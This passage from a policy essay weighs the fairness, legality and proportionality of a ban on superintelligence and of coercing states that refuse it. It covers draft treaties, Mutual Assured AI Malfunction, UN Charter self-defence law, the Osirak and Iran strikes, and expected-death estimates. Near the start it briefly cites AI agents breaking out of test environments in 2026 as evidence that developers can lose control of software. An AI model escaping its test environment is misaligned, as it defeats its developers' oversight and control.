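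The *proof of harm* is weaker for superintelligence than for any of the cases that governments have settled. Governments acted to protect the ozone layer in 1987, after scientists had measured a hole in it but before they had confirmed the cause. That is a good precedent for acting before the proof is complete, but those governments had a measurement and not just a forecast. The AI agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 are evidence that developers can lose control of software, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Solar geoengineering is the nearest match, though even there a volcanic eruption has provided some evidence of the effects. The bowhead dispute adds a warning, because the experts were wrong and the whalers under the ban had better information. The whalers could prove their point by counting whales, but a people that believes superintelligence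 is safe has no equally harmless way to prove it. The lack of evidence also weakens the builders' case, since they would be imposing a danger whose size they cannot measure either.

*Substitutes* reduce what the outvoted lose under a ban. A family whose refrigerator uses a gas other than CFCs has lost almost nothing, which largely explains why no government had to be outvoted on ozone. Narrow medical AI might replace some of what superintelligence could offer, but nobody knows how much. If it could deliver most of the cures within a decade or two, a ban on superintelligence would begin to resemble the ban on CFCs. Otherwise, a country that accepted the ban would be giving up something it could not replace.

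The greatest difference between the earlier decisions and one on superintelligence is whether states can opt out. Norway could object to the whaling ban and India could stay outside the nuclear treaty, but an effective prohibition on superintelligence could not allow either. Nor could the peoples endangered by a decision to build it opt out of the danger. Resolution 1540 allowed no opt-out either, but it required India to do roughly what it did anyway. None of the earlier decisions took something of great value from every state that wanted it and also denied them any lawful way to refuse. Precedent is therefore not enough to justify doing this to a people, and the case would have to rest mostly on the gravity of extinction.

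*Equal burdens* are more a matter of choice. States have accepted the nuclear treaty's unequal rule for decades, but the inequality gives outsiders a lasting reason to reject it. The draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues would also let states keep large models they already had. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drew partly on the nuclear treaty but left out its exception for states that already had the weapons. His text bans both the development and possession of systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for civilian and military use alike, so the leading countries would lose their largest models too. That is fairer to countries that have none, but it makes the leaders less likely to sign. Building superintelligence, by contrast, would give one state or company a power that no other had, whereas the nuclear powers had rivals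 with the same weapons.

A prohibition could allow *later revision* better than most earlier global decisions did, while a decision to build allows it least. Miotti's treaty requires a review of its limits at least once a year, with the expectation that they will fall as training methods improve. An international agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that developers could build superintelligence safely. The ozone treaty suggests that frequent revision can work when new evidence arrives and members share a goal. On whaling, some members wanted to manage the hunt and others wanted to end it for good, so scientific progress on safe catch limits no longer settled their disagreement. A ban on superintelligence could get stuck in the same way if some members feared the danger while others disliked the technology itself, so a people asked to accept a temporary ban would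 have good reason to ask which motive its partners had.

Solar geoengineering would be difficult to reverse because stopping suddenly after decades of spraying would bring back the suppressed warming within years. A government that started it would partly commit its successors to continuing, even if they opposed it. Later governments would have no choice at all if a superintelligence escaped its builders' control.

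## Judging whether a refusing state may be coerced

A single state that keeps building superintelligence can defeat a prohibition, so supporters of a prohibition have to decide what they would do about a state that refuses to comply. Most would start with trade restrictions and use force only as a last resort. Even where no prohibition exists, the arguments for force also apply to peoples who want to stop a builder that endangers them.

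### From withheld chips to military attack

The mildest step is to stop selling the holdout what it needs. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members restrict exports of AI chips and the machines that make them, mainly for sales to states outside the agreement. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires permission to sell outsiders any advanced chip, even one that does not run AI. Its definition of "advanced" covers any chip made with methods that factories were already using in 2011, which would include many of the chips in phones, cars and hospital scanners.

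Wider sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans come next. If these fail, Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on a project, seizure of its chips and military attacks on its hardware. A member may act when it has credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. The article covers states that never joined and states that have left. The action must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or use the attack as a pretext for changing a government.

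Scher and colleagues say that similar agreements often leave the use of force implicit. They spell it out because they think the threat is essential to the agreement and because written conditions might prevent abuse. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, that military force "may be required" against a state determined to press ahead. They think that saving the human race would justify limited military action, or even war if that state chose to escalate.

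Article XII lets a single member decide to attack. The Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and it acts only when the United States and China agree, so it could never rule against either of them without that government's own vote. Letting members decide alone also brings back the unilateralist's curse. If each of ten members had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to attack, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 40 per cent.

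The draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Article XII would therefore allow other states to attack a country for training a translation model as large as DeepSeek-V3 without authorisation. The country's only protection would be the requirement that an attack be necessary and proportionate.

### Threatening sabotage without a treaty

States might also threaten each other's projects without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that no great power would wait while a rival gained a decisive lead. Each side would threaten to disable the other's project, first through covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks. If both sides believed the threats, neither would make a serious attempt at superintelligence.

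MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to take revenge after an attack. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this description better fits the state building superintelligence, because the only state with superintelligence could dominate all the others. Stopping it would then be self-defence. This reply is strong when the builder wants dominance, but weaker when the builder is a people that wants new medicines and would share control, though rivals could not easily check its intentions.

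*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, gives reasons to doubt that the threats would succeed. Developers can restart from a saved version of their model, so sabotage would probably only delay them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have. Progress towards AI that does its own research is gradual, so it is hard to say when a rival has gone too far and even harder to detect this from abroad. To deter a state that expects enormous gains, others might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would increase the danger of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly objects that if developers learned to resist covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would be left.

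Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals would be tempted to attack anyway, so it is safer if they have warned each other and agreed on stages of escalation. They also hope the threats would push states to accept inspections. That seems plausible for two powers that can hurt each other, but the arrangement does not protect a country that cannot disable anyone's project.

### Whether endangered peoples may coerce a builder

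Article XII relies on the claim that superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone, so states may act in self-defence to stop it. If the claim is true, states have this right even without a treaty prohibiting superintelligence. Senegal would have it against the United States, and so would North Korea. A supporter of coercion who finds this alarming should either doubt the claim or insist that only a common body may act on it.

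A common body would have better standing than a state acting alone, much as a police officer may do things that a neighbour may not. But if there are no police, a neighbour may still remove fireworks from the cellar next door. The lack of a treaty therefore does not take away endangered peoples' right to act, though it is a good reason for them to seek wide agreement first.

A right to use force would be nearly useless against the countries most likely to build superintelligence. The United States and China lead in AI, and both have nuclear weapons. An air strike on a data centre in Texas could start a war that killed billions of people. In practice, force would therefore be used against countries without nuclear weapons, such as Brazil, even if an American laboratory was creating the same danger.

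Unequal enforcement is sometimes permissible. Police who cannot reach a well-guarded gangster may still arrest a burglar. Unequal enforcement is harder to defend here because the enforcers would be the states most able to break the rule themselves. Other governments would also learn that nuclear weapons protect an AI project, and some might try to acquire them.

Smaller countries have peaceful ways to put pressure on a nuclear power. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and factories in Taiwan produce most of the best AI chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could refuse to supply a project without adequate safeguards. The nuclear power might respond by withdrawing military protection, which would frighten Taiwan in particular, so even this resistance would work better if many countries joined it.

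### What the law allows

Refusing to sell chips is usually lawful, though trade treaties may limit it. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that an American embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The Court said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be, so a government needs the same legal justification to threaten an air strike as to launch one.

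Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". *Interpreting the right of nations to self-defence* reads this literally, as allowing a state only to repel an attack already under way. Many lawyers also accept force against an imminent attack. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *America's Airstrikes on Iran* discusses the usual test, which comes from a dispute over an American steamer, the *Caroline*. British forces crossed from Canada in 1837 and burned it because it was supplying rebels. The American secretary of state demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

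Some governments now read imminence more broadly and ask whether waiting would mean losing the last chance to prevent an attack. This reading helps the case for striking a superintelligence project, because the system might be impossible to stop after its launch. But states have widely rejected preventive force based on speculative threats, according to IFSH's *Legal aspects of attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities*. A lawyer explains in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that the attacker has to show that the threat is imminent.

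Even proof that a launch was imminent might not be enough to justify self-defence, because an accident is not an armed attack. The Soviet Union endangered its neighbours at Chernobyl but did not attack them. A builder that hoped to cure cancer and lost control of its system would be in a similar position. The self-defence argument is stronger against a builder that plans to use superintelligence to conquer its rivals.

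States that join a prohibition could not solve this problem by writing Article XII into a treaty. They could perhaps agree in advance to attacks on their own territory, but a treaty does not bind outsiders, so a promise among members not to regard a strike as aggression would not bind a non-member they struck. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

The Security Council could authorise force without proof of an attack, because the Charter lets it act against any "threat to the peace". It would need nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. This is the soundest legal basis for using force against most holdouts, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain could each veto action against themselves or a friendly state. Scher and colleagues suggest appealing to the Council before using force, but they do not require its approval.

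Finally, a state might plead *necessity*. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, also from 2001, let a state break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The state may not seriously damage an essential interest of the country it wrongs or of the international community. One of the commission's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside British waters, to burn the oil, and no government protested. Bombing a data centre would be different, because nobody was aboard the *Torrey Canyon* or still hoped to use it.

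Necessity also cannot excuse aggression, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory rule, one from which no state may depart. The plea might excuse breaking a trade agreement and perhaps some sabotage, but it would be a very weak defence of an air strike. A state that helped to create the danger cannot use the plea at all, so a government whose own companies had started the race to build superintelligence might be unable to rely on it.

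### How governments reacted to Osirak and Iran

Attacks on nuclear sites are the closest evidence of what governments accept in practice. On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel claimed to be defending itself against a future nuclear weapon, as *Self-defence?* notes. Twelve days later the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council also recognised Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear technology and said that Iraq deserved redress, but it did not punish Israel.

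The international response to Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a useful precedent for a people that refuses a ban on superintelligence, because governments defended Iraq's right to nuclear technology even though they had reason to fear Iraq having it. But Iraq had accepted international inspection of the reactor, so a state that let nobody inspect its AI project could not rely on this precedent to the same extent.

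Governments were more divided in 2025, when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June and the United States joined in on 22 June. After the first attacks, the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while many Muslim countries condemned Israel. Scholars who signed a petition on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog called both countries' attacks illegal. The attackers told the UN that they had acted in anticipatory and collective self-defence, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). The UN Security Council condemned nobody, but the American veto made this almost certain.

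The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while talks were still under way. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, argues in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that the American letter to the Council did not identify a legal basis for the attack. But Grunstein (2026) contends in *War against Iran* that Iran had been fighting the United States for decades, so the attack needed no new proof that a threat was imminent. Even if he is right, his argument would not cover an attack on a peaceful country that had merely refused to stop training AI.

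Hürriyet Daily News' *US, Israel defend strikes at UN as Iran alleges 'war crime'* (2026) reports that Russia and China condemned only the attackers, while other members of the Council mainly criticised Iran. So several powerful governments seem to have become more tolerant of such attacks since 1981, at least when an ally carries them out. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes towards sabotage to soften in the same way once security officials understand what superintelligence could do. But an ally's tolerance is poor evidence of a right to attack. The Statesman's *Self defence* warns that selective standards encourage other states to use similar excuses for aggressive wars.

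### Necessity, last resort and likely success

The just-war tradition offers moral tests that apply whatever the law allows. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer allows a state to strike first only if an enemy clearly intends to injure it, the enemy is actively preparing to do so, and waiting would greatly increase the danger. A superintelligence project might meet the second and third conditions even if its builders wished nobody harm. Supporters of a strike therefore have to argue that a large enough danger can justify it without hostile intent.

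The test of *necessity* rules out attacking a country just because it refuses to sign a prohibition. If Malawi has no large collection of AI chips, its refusal endangers no one, however long it lasts. Force could be necessary only against a project that might realistically produce superintelligence and that milder measures could not stop.

For force to be a *last resort*, the coalition must first have tried to win the holdout over. India and China joined the ozone treaty after its members offered money and extra time. A coalition that had offered a poor country only threats would not have reached its last resort. Sanctions alone have a mixed record. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of the cases in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) at least partly successful, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Sanctions can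 also take years to work, a serious problem if a launch is months away.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as evidence of *likely success*, under the heading "This method has worked before," but later events count against them. Inspectors lost access to the sites and could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Opinio Juris. Eight months after the strike, a much larger war began. Iran fired on American bases in the Gulf, and Iranian media reported that a strike had killed at least 85 people at a girls' school, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. The two countries were still exchanging fire in July 2026, according to Iran's account in the Tehran Times' *Iran defends legitimate right to self-defense, urges UNSC to halt US aggression*.

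The American ambassador also told Iranians in February that their freedom was at hand, and Iran accused the attackers of seeking regime change. Article XII forbids using an attack to bring about regime change, but governments may find it hard to keep to such limits once a war has started.

Osirak is also a discouraging example. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack turned a hesitant Iraqi effort into a secret and determined weapons programme. A state that lost a data centre to an air strike might likewise hide the next one and could keep copies of its models elsewhere. It would still need chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best ones for months or years. Withholding chips may therefore slow a holdout more than bombing would, with far less danger of war.

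### Proportionality and disputed estimates

Suppose a holdout's project has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. An air strike would lower that chance only to 6 per cent, because the holdout might rebuild. It would also raise the chance of nuclear war by 3 percentage points. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine.

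If extinction would kill eight billion people and nuclear war would kill five billion, the strike prevents 320 million expected deaths and causes 150 million. It looks proportionate, but only on these estimates. The table shows the results of changing one estimate at a time.

| Estimate | Expected deaths prevented | Expected deaths caused |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition's figures | 320 million | 150 million |
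| The project's danger is 1%, as the target claims | 32 million | 150 million |
| The strike removes only a tenth of the danger | 80 million | 150 million |
| The chance of nuclear war rises by 7 points | 320 million | 350 million |

If the other figures stay the same, the strike prevents more deaths than it causes only when the project's danger is above about 4.7 per cent. Informed estimates fall on both sides of that figure. The target's leaders could therefore accept the coalition's method and reject its conclusion without being foolish or dishonest.

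They could also count the cures that the strike would delay. If superintelligence would halve the 62 million annual deaths, and the strike postponed it by two years, another 62 million people would die. The danger would then have to exceed about 6.6 per cent to justify the strike. Someone who cares about future generations might set the figure lower. If extinction is ten times as bad as the death of everyone now alive, a danger of about 0.5 per cent is enough. Such reasoning could make a coalition willing to risk nuclear war over a danger that many informed people consider remote.

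The strike would also expose people outside both countries to a risk they had not accepted. If a nuclear war killed people everywhere at the same rate, the strike would lower the Senegalese farmer's chance of being killed from 10 to about 8 per cent on the coalition's figures, and the coalition might be able to justify it to him on that basis. On the target's figures, the strike would raise his chance of being killed from 1 to about 2.5 per cent. The coalition would then be increasing his risk without his consent, which is what it accuses the builder of doing.

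A coalition that acts on its own estimates of the danger is judging its own case. It could instead ask assessors whom neither side controls to estimate the danger, and attack only if a strike would be proportionate across most of the range of their estimates. Informed people now disagree so much about the danger that a strike with a substantial risk of nuclear war would probably fail this test. Withholding advanced AI chips would pass it much more easily.

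### Whether a state that understood the danger would still refuse

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that force would rarely be needed, because no state that understood the danger would want to build superintelligence. They compare building it to suicide and note that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. If the leaders of several great powers sincerely believed that their own lives depended on a ban, a sceptical leader elsewhere would probably not want to test their resolve to enforce it.

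This is a good answer if the evidence of danger becomes overwhelming, since each government would then gladly hold back as long as the others did. A convincing demonstration of the danger would reduce the number of holdouts more easily than any threat would.

As an answer to present disagreement, the claim that everyone who understands the threat would agree assumes what it needs to prove. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that a state might hold out because its leaders believe superintelligence has a 95 per cent chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They treat this as a failure to understand the threat. Yet many AI researchers have given estimates close to 5 per cent, and LeCun would give a much lower figure. If all these people count as not understanding, the claim is true only by definition.

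A people could also agree about the danger and still refuse, as the shorter-lived people in the earlier example might if the risk were 35 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the real risk is close to 100 per cent, which no people would accept, but that estimate is the one in dispute.

Sincere and reasonable dissent does not give a people the right to endanger everyone else, just as police may take the keys from a driver who honestly believes he is sober. But such dissent does affect how far others may go to stop the project, because the dissenters might be right. If the danger turns out not to exist, a coalition that withheld chips can resume sales and compensate the people it held back, but one that went to war cannot compensate those who were killed.
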